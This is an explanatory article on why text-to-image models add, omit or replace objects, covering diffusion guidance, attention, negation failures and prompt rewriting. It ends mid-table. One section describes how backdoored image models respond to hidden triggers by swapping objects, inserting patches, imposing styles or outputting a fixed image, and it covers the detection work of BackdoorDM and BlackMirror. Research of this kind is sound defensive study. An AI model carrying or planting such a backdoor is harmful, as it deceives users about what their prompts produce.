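# Spurious and unintended content in text-to-image models

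## How a prompt becomes an image, and what counts as unintended

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E, Imagen and FLUX turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The picture often contains objects that the prompt does not mention, or lacks objects that it asks for. Such a mismatch is a benign deviation if nobody deliberately put it into the model, and implanted content if someone deliberately trained the model to produce something against or beyond the prompt. A viewer can rarely tell which it is from a single image, partly because of how the model builds the image.

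### One generation, step by step

Stable Diffusion is a convenient example because its design is public. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) explains to non-experts how it generates an image. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder then converts the tokens into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Stable Diffusion's encoder is CLIP, a network that links text with images, so the vectors contain some information about how things look.

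The picture itself starts as random noise. A second network, the denoiser, estimates which part of the current state is noise, the program removes some of that estimate, and the loop repeats, typically for dozens of rounds. The denoiser learned this skill on real images with captions: developers add a known amount of noise to an image and train the network to guess what they added. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the design behind Stable Diffusion, write the training goal as minimising

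$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that the developers added, $z_t$ the noisy image at step $t$, $y$ the caption, $\tau_\theta(y)$ its encoded form and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's guess. Their main innovation was to run the loop on a compressed version of the image, which costs far less computing, and to expand the result to full-size pixels in one pass at the end. The compression discards fine detail that viewers barely notice. What is in the scene, a dog or a cat, is therefore a matter for the denoising loop.

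The prompt enters that loop through cross-attention, the part of the model that links each word to regions of the image. At every step the network computes a query vector for each location in the image, and a key vector and a value vector for each token. It compares queries with keys to get a table of weights,

$$M = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

in which $M_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ at location $i$ and $d$ is the length of the vectors. Each location then receives the average of the value vectors, weighted by its row of $M$. When Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted these weights for Google's Imagen, the pixels of a bear lined up with the word "bear". They also saw that the structure of the image is in place after the early steps.

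The seed is the number that fixes the random starting noise. Running the same model with the same prompt, settings and seed reproduces the image, while changing the seed changes the image drastically. Hertz and colleagues held the seed fixed and replaced "lemon cake" in a prompt with other kinds of cake, and the structure of the resulting images had hardly anything to do with the original. Fixing the seed therefore isn't enough to isolate the effect of a word, because editing the word also changes other parts of the image.

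The last ingredient is guidance, the setting that strengthens the prompt's pull. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to denoise both with and without a condition, by discarding the condition at random during training. (Their condition was an image category; in a text-to-image model it is the prompt.) At each step of generation the program makes both predictions and extrapolates from one through the other. With their formula slightly rearranged:

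$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z)]$$

Here $c$ is the condition and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $s = 1$ the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, the process also moves away from the prediction without the prompt, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains. For example, if the prediction for some number is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7 gives 0.9, well above both.

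Higher guidance makes images follow the prompt more closely but vary less, a trade-off that Ho and Salimans measured directly. GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all adopted the method. It cannot select which parts of a prompt's effect to amplify. If the word "horse" shifts the prediction towards a horse with a rider, the formula multiplies the whole shift, including the part that adds the rider.

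### Newer designs

Many recent models no longer use separate cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX place text and image tokens in one sequence and apply joint attention to all of them (*ContextGen*, 2025), so any token can draw on any other (*Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, 2026). *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) found that attention between image tokens and particular words in these two model families still matches the right parts of the picture, although some layers give extremely noisy attention maps.

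Such a match does not necessarily mean that the image tokens keep drawing information directly from the word. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen-Image, whose text encoder is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and can answer questions about a picture. Such an encoder wraps the prompt in formatting tokens left over from its use in chat. On 553 short prompts, five of these tokens received 76% of the attention that image tokens gave to text, although they carry almost no information about the prompt when they leave the encoder. With much longer prompts the share fell to 29%, but each formatting token still received about seven times as much attention as the average prompt token. Interventions on the tokens revealed an indirect route: the meaning of the prompt enters the image tokens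 in the first layer, the formatting tokens pick it up from them in the second, and deeper layers get it from the formatting tokens. For such models, a heat map for the word "umbrella" is weaker evidence about why an umbrella did or did not appear than it was for Imagen in 2022.

Another family of generators, called autoregressive models, produces images the way language models produce text. *Semantic Context Matters* (2025) describes how these models cut an image into patches, translate each patch into an entry from a fixed visual vocabulary, and predict the entries one after another. Randomness comes from the choice of each entry rather than from starting noise. According to *RubricRL* (2025), a single network can handle text and image tokens together, as in Chameleon and Emu3, while hybrids such as DreamLLM attach a separate diffusion stage to a language model. *Image Generation Models*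 (2026) reports that the autoregressive approach handles context well but requires computation that grows with the square of the sequence length. The discussion of mismatches below applies to both families because it concerns only the prompt and the finished image.

### Additions, omissions and substitutions

Let $P$ be the set of objects that the prompt names and $I$ the set of objects in the image. Then

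$$\text{matched} = P \cap I, \qquad \text{additions} = I \setminus P, \qquad \text{omissions} = P \setminus I$$

An addition is an object in the image that the prompt does not mention, and an omission is an object in the prompt that the image lacks. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for finding tampered models, calls additions "new", omissions "lost", and objects that appear in both the prompt and the image "safe".

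Suppose a prompt names a dog and an umbrella, and the image shows a dog, a tree and a cat. The dog is a match, the tree and the cat are additions, and the umbrella is an omission.

A substitution is an omission and an addition together, as when the model draws a requested dog as a cat. The pairing is less clear in the example above, where the cat or the tree may have replaced the umbrella, or the umbrella may have been left out and the other two added for unrelated reasons. Set subtraction can't distinguish these possibilities, so someone has to look at the picture or generate more images. The sets also don't record number or appearance, so both differences are empty when a prompt for three dogs yields two, or a prompt for a red umbrella yields a blue one.

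### Object, attribute and relation

Researchers often call such mismatches "hallucinations", a term borrowed from work on language models, but they disagree on what it covers. In a short position paper, *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban (2025) reserve the term for what a model adds beyond the prompt. Scores that check only for the requested items miss these additions, which the paper divides into three kinds.

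- **Object hallucination** is an entity that the prompt does not mention. "A bowl of apples" yields apples and oranges, "a horse" comes with a rider, and "a street with cars" includes pedestrians or bicycles.
- **Attribute hallucination** is a property that the prompt leaves open. "A doctor" is consistently a man in a white coat, "a wedding cake" is always tall, tiered and white, and "a child" smiles outdoors in polished clothing.
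- **Relation hallucination** is a connection that the prompt does not state. "A man and a dog" becomes a man walking a dog on a leash. The woman of "a woman and a laptop" is typing, and the child of "a child and a book" is reading.

On this account a missing object is "object neglect", a separate failure. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines "hallucination" far more broadly, as any inconsistency with the prompt or with established knowledge about the world. Its examples are pears instead of peaches, a triangular clock instead of an oval one, and a computer mouse above a book instead of to its right. All three break an explicit instruction. The rider on the horse breaks none and is hard to call inconsistent with the prompt "a horse". The central cases of one definition are therefore borderline under the other, and hallucination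 rates from different papers may measure quite different things. The terms "addition" and "omission" avoid this ambiguity.

The attribute and relation kinds have a further difficulty. Kasaei and Rohban count any attribute that the prompt does not imply. Read literally, their definition includes every image of a wedding cake, because the cake must have some colour and some height. Nearly all of their examples contain a word like "always" or "consistently", so a better reading is that the cake is white in image after image, which no single image can show. Objects are easier to handle because an image can leave the rider out.

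### Why a tree may be fine and a missing umbrella is not

The tree and the umbrella both appear in the set differences, but they are not equally bad. A prompt specifies what the user wants and leaves nearly everything else open. The model has to fill the rest of the frame, and a tree behind the dog doesn't contradict the prompt. Kasaei and Rohban attribute many object additions to a model's assumptions about "scene completion". Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*. A model asked for an apple may draw one hanging from a tree, and they call the tree logical but still count it as an addition. The model may also draw an apple tree with no apples, which is an omission. The user explicitly asked for the apple, so assumptions about what scenes usually contain can't justify leaving it out.

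The cat is harder to classify. It doesn't contradict the prompt, and dogs and cats do share gardens, but no scene needs a cat to be complete, and this one draws the viewer's attention away from the dog. There is no sharp boundary between background and error, so people have to judge where one ends and the other begins. *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Scene-Graph based Question-Answering Agent* (2024) tries to set that boundary empirically. Annotators scored 12,000 images generated by three models from 1,000 prompts, and the researchers used human evaluations to set criteria for when an extraneous object is unreasonable. Without a judgement of this kind, a count of additions mostly measures how much scenery a model generates.

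### Three sources of an apparent deviation

Inspecting thousands of images by eye is impractical, so a program, usually a vision-language model (VLM), lists the objects in each one. The VLM's mistakes can then look like deviations from the prompt. In the worked example, the image model may have added the tree because of an association it learned in training, or because someone deliberately trained it to add trees. It is also possible that the image contains no tree and the VLM reported one by mistake. Similarly, the umbrella may be clearly visible in the image but missing from the VLM's list.

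Reading errors can produce every pattern in the previous sections. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image-reading model that describes apples as peaches. If that model reads a correct picture of apples, the sets will show one omission and one addition, which together look like a substitution that never happened. *BlackMirror* guards against this by running the VLM several times on the same image and keeping only objects that appear in at least half of the runs. This removes occasional errors but not those the VLM makes every time.

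Experiments by Li and colleagues also show that a mismatch alone proves little. They tested *BlackMirror* on tampered versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using prompts half of which contained nothing to set off the tampering. When they switched off the detector's second stage, so that a mismatch was enough to raise an alarm, it flagged an average of 93% of the harmless prompts, and all of them in seven of the eight test settings. All of these false alarms came from the model's ordinary tendencies or from the VLM's reading of the images.

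### What a backdoor does to an image

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase or character. Without the trigger, the model follows the prompt about as well as an untampered one. Li and colleagues list four visible effects of backdoors, following *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark by Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025).

The backdoor may replace an object, so that a prompt for a dog yields a cat while the rest of the scene stays as requested. It may insert a patch, a preset pattern that covers part of the image or lies faintly over all of it. It may impose a style, such as Picasso's, on whatever the prompt describes. It may also produce one fixed image regardless of the rest of the prompt. Lin and colleagues add a fifth possibility, in which the backdoor adds an extra object without changing the requested content.

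These effects change the object sets in different ways. A replaced object is a substitution, and an extra object is an addition. A fixed image usually removes everything the user requested. A patch counts as an addition only if the reading program recognises it as an object. An imposed style can leave both set differences empty, because a dog and an umbrella in the style of Picasso still count as a dog and an umbrella.

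A cat that appears in place of a dog looks the same whether a backdoor or a benign deviation caused it. The backdoor's cat depends on a trigger in the prompt, and it tends to persist when the rest of the prompt changes. Other implanted content needs no trigger. Vice and colleagues imagine a country that commissions a model for its tourism office and has the national flag blended into the images, an addition that is deliberate but not hidden.

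## Why models add objects nobody asked for

Most additions can arise from normal training. A text-to-image model learns from pictures paired with captions, and captions leave out much of what a picture shows. A photo of a saddled horse and its rider in front of a fence may be captioned only "horse". The model learns to associate that caption with everything in the picture, including what the caption omits.

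Suppose a training set contains 100 images captioned "horse", and 60 of them show a rider. A model that learned this data faithfully will include a rider in about 60% of its pictures for the prompt "horse". The user did not ask for a rider, but the model has reproduced its training data correctly.

How often a model adds a rider to a picture of a horse depends on how people write captions as well as on how often horses have riders. If 100 training pictures are captioned "horse" and 60 of them show a rider, a model that reproduces those proportions will add a rider 60% of the time when prompted with "horse". Adding 40 pictures of riders captioned "horse and rider" raises the share of pictures with riders to 71% (100 of 140) but leaves that rate at 60%. If the captions had mentioned every rider, only the 40 riderless pictures would be captioned "horse", and the model would add no riders. The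 objects that a model is most likely to add unprompted are therefore those that often appear with the named object and that captions often omit.

It's harder to show that this happens in a real model. The example was inspired by Kasaei and Rohban's horse with a rider, but they offer no measurements. *MMDT* (2025), a broad set of safety and reliability tests, includes prompts that break common pairings, such as a request for Abbey Road with only two musicians. FLUX and DALL-E 3 did best on average across its co-occurrence tests. *MMDT* interprets good results on the broken pairings as a sign of more diverse training data, but the models also differ in size, design and text encoder, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Testing the cause requires changing the captions and retraining the model.

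### Richer captions

Developers now routinely change training captions, though usually to improve their models in general rather than to study additions. An early landmark was OpenAI's 2023 report on DALL-E 3, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues. Today, another model looks at each training picture and writes a new description. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) treats web captions as context rather than as the truth. When a caption matches its picture only moderately well, the captioning model receives both and writes an improved version that keeps names and other details the pixels alone don't reveal.

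Richer captions narrow the gap between caption and image but don't close it. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes generating short, medium and long captions for the same picture. When an original caption also exists, training uses a generated one with probability 0.8, choosing among the three lengths with equal probability. Training therefore uses a short generated caption about 27% of the time (0.8 × 1/3), and a short caption leaves out much of the scene. Some of this is probably unavoidable, because a model trained only on long captions might handle a one-word prompt badly.

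Generated captions also introduce errors. Training pipelines often crop images, and a caption written for the full image may name an object that the crop removed. *i1* (2026) avoids this by cropping before captioning. Its experiments come closer to a causal test than the comparison in *MMDT*, because the researchers trained a baseline model on the same images with different sets of captions. Several captions per image gave better results than one, especially when images were scarce. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) looks for a related error by listing the objects that a detailed caption names and asking GPT-4o, a vision-language model, whether each is visible in the image.

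Better overall performance doesn't necessarily mean fewer additions. The horse example suggests that leaving riders out of captions leads a model to add them to its images. One could test this by training two models on identical pictures, with captions that mention the riders for only one model, and then counting the riders each generates for the prompt "horse".

Some evidence also suggests that the faithful-model account is incomplete. A faithful model given a short prompt should produce the full variety of pictures that share that caption, including horses without riders. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found that many models instead produce a narrow range of images when the prompt only names a category. Detailed captions taken from real pictures widened the range considerably. Because the researchers changed the prompts, the effect of detail on variety is causal, but their comparison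 doesn't explain why short prompts give such uniform results. Guidance is an obvious possible cause.

### How guidance changes the share

An idealised formula shows what guidance is supposed to do:

$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common an image $x$ is overall, $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the image has the caption $c$, and $w$ corresponds to the guidance scale. At $w=1$ the formula is Bayes' rule and gives the ordinary distribution of images with that caption. Larger values of $w$ give more weight to images for which the caption is especially likely.

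Take two equally common kinds of image whose probabilities of carrying the caption are 0.8 and 0.4. The first kind's share is

$$\frac{0.8^w}{0.8^w + 0.4^w}$$

which is 67% at $w=1$ and 89% at $w=3$. If the first kind has a rider and the second doesn't, guidance has turned a frequent addition into a near-constant one, with no change to the model or the prompt.

Guidance does not necessarily amplify whatever is common. The table gives three invented examples that all produce the same 60% of riders at $w=1$.

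| How common rider and riderless images are | Probability of the caption "horse" (rider, riderless) | Riders at $w=1$ | Riders at $w=3$ | Riders at $w=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 0.6, 0.4 | 60% | 77% | 94% |
| 60 to 40 | Equal | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 75 to 25 | 0.4, 0.8 | 60% | 27% | 2% |

In the bottom row, riders are very common, but captioners usually mention them, so the caption "horse" alone suggests a horse without a rider. Guidance amplifies this evidence and nearly eliminates the riders. Its effect on an extra object depends on how much more likely the caption is with the object than without it.

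In practice, guided sampling only approximates this formula. To sample from the idealised distribution, the program would have to work out that distribution first and then follow noisy versions of it. Instead, it combines its two predictions at every noise level. *What does guidance do?* (2024) proves, for a simple setting, that this produces a different distribution.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solve another simplified case exactly. In their model, the images that match a prompt form several clusters, while the prediction without the prompt knows only one broad cluster. Guidance then has two effects. It exaggerates what distinguishes each cluster: if a cluster's centre is $\mu_k$ and the overall centre is $\bar{\mu}$, guidance of strength $\gamma$ moves the cluster to

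$$\bar{\mu} + \gamma(\mu_k - \bar{\mu})$$

It also skews the results towards the one image that the process would produce from starting noise of exactly zero, which reduces variety.

In the one-dimensional version of their model, the worked example becomes two well-separated clusters that hold 67% and 33% of the images. Under guidance, the larger cluster's share becomes $\Phi(\sqrt{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(2/3))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\gamma=3$ that is about 77%, compared with 89% from the idealised formula. The larger cluster's share grows in both calculations, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the approximation.

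Pfrommer and colleagues also found both effects in large pretrained image models. They changed the guidance strength and kept the model the same, so guidance caused the changes. But they measured shifts in image features, which don't translate directly into a number of riders.

### Words that bring other objects with them

In prompts longer than one word, the model's associations with one word can conflict with something else the user requested. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, call this a contextual contradiction. It occurs when the model associates concept A with a concept C that is incompatible with concept B. For example, a wolf can howl at midday, but the model associates howling wolves with night and the moon, and night is incompatible with midday.

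Attention maps can link an object nobody asked for to a word in the prompt. In a picture of a howling wolf, the word "howling" was linked to the wolf's mouth and also to the moon, which the prompt didn't mention. The word "dragon" was linked to flames in the same way. The maps suggest which word an addition came from, but they show only that the word and the object go together. The moon might be there because of "howling", or it might be there for another reason and be linked to "howling" only because that is the most closely related word in the prompt.

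Their intervention is more informative. They replaced troublesome words during the early denoising steps, because later steps can hardly change an image's layout. When they used the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday" throughout, a night scene with a moon formed almost immediately. When they started with a dog and a bird instead and switched to the original prompt later, the scene stayed in daylight and the animals turned into a wolf and a bat. This is causal evidence that the original words helped produce the moon, although for this case it rests on a single illustrated prompt. The substitute has to suit the scene. When they replaced the flying bat with a rat, the early layout contained no flying animal, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings.

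The full method, Stage-Aware Prompting, automates the replacement. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, reads the prompt, looks for contradictions and writes up to three prompts for successive stages of generation. The image model needs no retraining. Huberman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of prompts:

- Whoops! has 500 prompts for pictures that defy common sense.
- Whoops-Hard is a selection of 100 particularly difficult prompts from Whoops!.
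- ContraBench has 40 prompts that ChatGPT proposed and people filtered for clear contradictions.

GPT-4o rated how well each image matched its prompt from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the ratings by 20 and averaged them over three seeds.

| Model | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev with staged prompts | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
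| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with staged prompts | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |

The method raised FLUX's average rating on Whoops-Hard from about 2.2 to 3.1 out of 5. On simple prompts without contradictions, the scores were 93.1 with the method and 93.5 without it, so the method doesn't seem to do much harm there.

GPT-4o both wrote the staged prompts and graded the results, which could favour the method, but two other results make this less worrying. FLUX also improved on all three sets, though by less, when Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller language model, wrote the prompts. In a study, 61 participants preferred the staged images for accuracy in 81% of comparisons with plain FLUX and 70% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion 3.

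The ratings measure the overall match with the prompt and don't separate an added moon from a missing bat. They support the claim that early associations interfere with unusual prompts, but don't show how many additions those associations cause. Huberman and colleagues attribute 63% of the remaining failures to a badly chosen substitute and 33% to things the image model can't draw whatever the prompt, such as an empty swimming pool.

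### Objects that the prompt mentions but does not request

A user who writes "a street with no elephant" may get an elephant. Under the definitions in the previous section, this isn't an addition, because the prompt mentions the elephant. A program that ignores negation would even list the elephant as a requested object and record a correct picture, one without an elephant, as an omission. Negated objects therefore need a separate category for objects that are mentioned but not requested.

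Training captions are a likely reason that models draw objects a prompt says to leave out. People describe what a picture contains, and hardly anyone would caption a street "no elephant". A model therefore sees many elephants paired with the word "elephant" and very few examples of how "no" changes the picture. This is an inference rather than a measured cause, but it fits the expectation in *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) that progress on negation will probably require training examples that contain it.

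Testing whether the word itself produces the object requires comparing the negated prompt with one that doesn't mention the object. Huang, Kim and colleagues did this for eight image generators in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026). They wrote prompts such as one for a bathroom with no horse in it, replaced the unwanted object's name with a blank, and counted how often the object appeared with each version. They also collected 62 negated prompts from real users, but these had no blank version for comparison.

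| Generator | Object appears when negated | Object appears with a blank instead | Object appears in real users' negated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2% | 2% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 12% | 3% | 38% |
| Ideogram v3 | 8% | 2% | 55% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43% | 2% | 70% |
| Qwen-Image | 64% | 1% | 72% |
| OmniGen2 | 51% | 1% | 67% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 34% | 0% | 69% |
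| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 64% | 1% | 70% |

For Qwen-Image, the horse or its equivalent appears in 64% of images when the prompt rules it out and in 1% when the prompt doesn't name it. The scene alone can't explain this difference, so mentioning the object causes it to appear. The three commercial systems (the top three rows) do much better on these prompts, which follow simple templates, but their advantage shrinks on real users' prompts. Those prompts have no matching version that leaves the object unmentioned, so some of the objects may have been likely in the scene anyway.

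Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger test in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. They paired each negated prompt with a positive one and scored three open models on about 152,000 pairs, using programs that estimate whether the negated content is visible. The score is the content's estimated presence under the positive prompt minus its estimated presence under the negated prompt, so a perfect model scores 1. FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 all scored below 0.04, and GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored about 0.09.

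The scores are this low partly because of the programs used to measure them. One of the three, a version of CLIP, barely distinguished positive images from negated ones. People counted more successes than the index showed, but they still found the negated content in 87.3% of the negated images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. Usually the word "no" had too little effect. The models almost never reversed the instruction by drawing the content only when the prompt ruled it out.

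The 87.3% is much higher than the rates for open models in the first column of the table, probably in large part because the prompts differ. Gautam and colleagues negate the main subject of a scene, such as the tiger in a jungle clearing, or a property, such as a lamp being lit. Huang and colleagues negate a stray horse in a bathroom. Gautam and colleagues had no blank prompts, so their figure measures how often negated content still appears, but not how often mentioning it was the cause.

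The wording of a negation also matters. All three open models responded most to an ordinary word with the opposite meaning, such as "dirty" instead of "clean". Prefixes such as "un-" had less effect, and plain "no" or "not" had the least. This fits the caption explanation, because captions use the word "dirty" for pictures of dirty things.

Elfatairy and colleagues tested negated properties and relations while requiring every named object to be present, so that a model couldn't satisfy "a non-red cup" by leaving out the cup. They generated 211,200 images with eleven model configurations. Averaged over the configurations, colour accuracy was 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" and 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". If the word "red" had no influence when negated, "a non-red cup" should be the easier prompt, since a cup can have many colours other than red. The word apparently makes a red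 cup more likely even when "non-" precedes it. They didn't test prompts that leave the colour open, so this remains an inference.

It's less clear where in the model the negation gets lost. Elfatairy and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version that used NegationCLIP, a text encoder trained to handle negation. Overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. That might mean the denoiser can't use a better encoding of "not", but the two runs also had different guidance scales, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

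Huang and colleagues measured attention in FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image. For each prompt that mentioned an object without requesting it, they wrote a control prompt that did request it. An object that was only mentioned received 83% to 90% as much attention as when it was requested. Words such as "no" and "without" received less attention than ordinary words. Images with more attention on the object's name also contained the unwanted object more often. These results are correlations, since nobody changed the attention directly. Attention weights also measure how much the image draws on a word, not what information it takes from that word. In principle, the encoded word "elephant" could already contain the information that the elephant should be absent.

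Besides negation, the same study tests prompts in which an object exists only in someone's thoughts, in a comparison, or out of view. Given "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", one model put a tiger on the team's emblem. Given a prompt about a man with a message on the hidden side of his whiteboard, another model showed the message. The eight generators wrongly drew the object in 32% to 62% of images for comparisons, 53% to 89% for thoughts and 69% to 95% for hidden objects. When a blank replaced the object's name in the prompt, the object appeared in at most 9% of images.

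These rates describe difficult prompts because, except for negation, the researchers kept only prompts that Gemini had already failed on in a trial. On real users' prompts, the average rate was 28% for comparisons and 51% for thoughts, but still 80% for hidden objects. Only 202 of 10,000 randomly drawn user prompts fell into any of the four groups. Claude Opus 5 labelled the images. On whether a model had made the mistake, it agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with one another.

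Many image programs have a separate field for unwanted content, called a negative prompt. It avoids the word "no" altogether. The program typically uses the prediction for the unwanted content, $c^-$, in place of the prediction without a prompt:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z, c^-) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z, c^-)]$$

At scales above 1, the process moves away from pictures of elephants, and the model never has to interpret a negation. But the user has to know in advance what to exclude. Huang and colleagues point out that someone who describes a coach as fierce as a tiger is unlikely to add that the picture shouldn't include a tiger.

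### Prompts that change before generation

Some additions come from a language model that runs before the image model. Many services use one to expand the user's prompt into a detailed description. In experiments by Huang and colleagues with two such rewriters, Ideogram's Magic Prompt and the official rewriter for Qwen-Image, the average prompt grew from 19 tokens to 118. Expansion makes sense for image models trained on long captions, but the rewriter has to add details the user didn't supply.

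Suppose a user types "a dog in a park", the rewriter adds a bench and a kite, and the image shows a dog, a bench, a kite and a squirrel. Let $P_u$ be the objects in the user's prompt, $P_r$ those in the rewritten prompt and $I$ those in the image. The user's additions then split into two groups:

$$I \setminus P_u = \big[(I \cap P_r) \setminus P_u\big] \cup \big[I \setminus (P_u \cup P_r)\big]$$

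The image model drew the bench and the kite in the left-hand group because its rewritten prompt requested them, but it added the squirrel in the right-hand group itself. Only someone with the rewritten prompt can tell the difference. Ideogram returns its rewritten prompts, but GPT-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image don't reveal theirs, according to Huang and colleagues. The open models in their experiments received the user's exact words.

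Rewriting prompts can also remove unwanted objects. Huang and colleagues gave five open models the original prompts and versions rewritten by Ideogram and Qwen, so differences between the results come from the text. On prompts with negation, thoughts and comparisons, Ideogram's rewrites eliminated 58% of the inappropriate objects and Qwen's eliminated 21%. But Qwen's rewrites raised the rate of inappropriate objects for Qwen-Image from 64% to 81% on negated prompts, and raised it for all five models on prompts with hidden objects.

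The difference seems to depend on whether the rewriter removes the object's name. Ideogram's rewriter often deletes the name of an object that shouldn't appear, while Qwen's tends to state that the object is absent, which keeps the name in the prompt. Images rarely contained the object after its name was deleted, but when the name remained in any form, the object appeared inappropriately in 38% to 84% of images. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between original and rewritten prompts, because the rewriters determined which names were deleted, and those may have been the easier cases. Still, the result agrees with the experiment in which a blank replaced the name.

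Hidden prompt rewriting complicates comparisons between commercial and open systems. GPT-Image-1.5 drew the unwanted object in only 2% of images for templated negated prompts. Its image model may handle "no horse" well, or its rewriter may delete the word "horse" before the image model receives the prompt.

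## Why models leave out or replace requested objects

A model that draws dogs and bicycles well separately may still leave one out when a prompt asks for both. Chang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement*, measured how often this happens in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They started with 80 prompts, each naming one everyday object, and had GPT-3.5 combine them into natural-sounding prompts with two or three objects. People then checked the images.

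| Objects in the prompt | Prompts | Incorrect images | Omissions among incorrect images | Omissions among all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Two | 3,160 | 50.4% | 93.4% | 47.1% |
| Three | 3,160 | 86.0% | 94.0% | 80.8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The fourth column would be misleading on its own because omissions account for every error with single objects, but that is only two images if each prompt produced one. The other errors in the table were blends, in which the features of several objects merged into one.

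If the objects didn't affect each other, a model that fails on 2.5% of single objects would fail on about 5% of pairs and 7% of triples. The actual rates are more than ten times as high. Stable Diffusion 2.1 can draw nearly all of these objects, so most of the failures come from requesting them together. It is a 2022 model, so its error rates are not a guide to current systems, but researchers have studied the inner workings of these older models most closely.

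### How a cat can crowd out a dog

In a model with cross-attention, the weights of all the prompt's tokens add up to 1 at each location in the image. If the prompt is "a cat and a dog", a larger weight for "cat" at a location leaves less for "dog".

1. At first the image is noise, and no region belongs to either animal. The words "cat" and "dog" have similar keys, so they tend to match the same locations.
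2. The softmax turns these matches into weights. Leaving the other tokens aside, if "cat" scores 0.4 higher than "dog" at some location, the weights are 60% and 40%. The location receives cat and dog information in those proportions.
3. The denoiser uses this mixture to update the image. The location now looks slightly more like a cat, so its next query probably matches "cat" better. If the lead grows to 2, the weights become 88% and 12%.
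4. The layout settles during the early steps. If "dog" leads in some region by then, a dog can form there. If it leads nowhere, the image has no dog. If the two words stay close together in the same region, the result is a blend of both animals.

The growing lead in the third step is an inference from the design. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024) describe the same two failures in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*. The model blends the two animals when both words have similarly weak responses, and leaves one out when the other's word dominates. The researchers also found that words with similar vectors, such as "penguin" and "panda", are more likely to activate overlapping areas.

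Chen and colleagues tested 400 prompts that each named two animals. They sorted the images with an object detector, which agreed with people only 81% of the time. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both animals separately in only 12% of images and blended them in 20%. In the manual count, only about 3% of images for two-object prompts showed blends. The rate may be lower because that count included objects as different as a bicycle and a donut, though the models and methods also differed.

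The model may also draw two cats, which counts as an omission without an addition.

### Weak, spread-out or overlapping attention

Competition for a region is only one way to explain a missing dog. Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem*, compared three explanations:

- The word "dog" may receive too little attention. They measured this as its average weight over the image.
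- Its attention may be too spread out to form one animal. They measured the average squared distance from the centre of the word's attention map, giving more weight to locations with more attention.
- Its attention may overlap with that of "cat". They measured this in four ways.

For the overlap measures, let $p$ and $q$ be the attention maps of "cat" and "dog", each rescaled to sum to 1, and let $c_p$ and $c_q$ be their centres. The table applies the formulas to an invented image with two locations, one unit apart. In the separate maps, "cat" has 90% of its attention on the left and "dog" has 90% on the right. In the identical maps, both have 90% on the left.

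| Measure | Formula | Separate maps | Identical maps |
|---|---|---|---|
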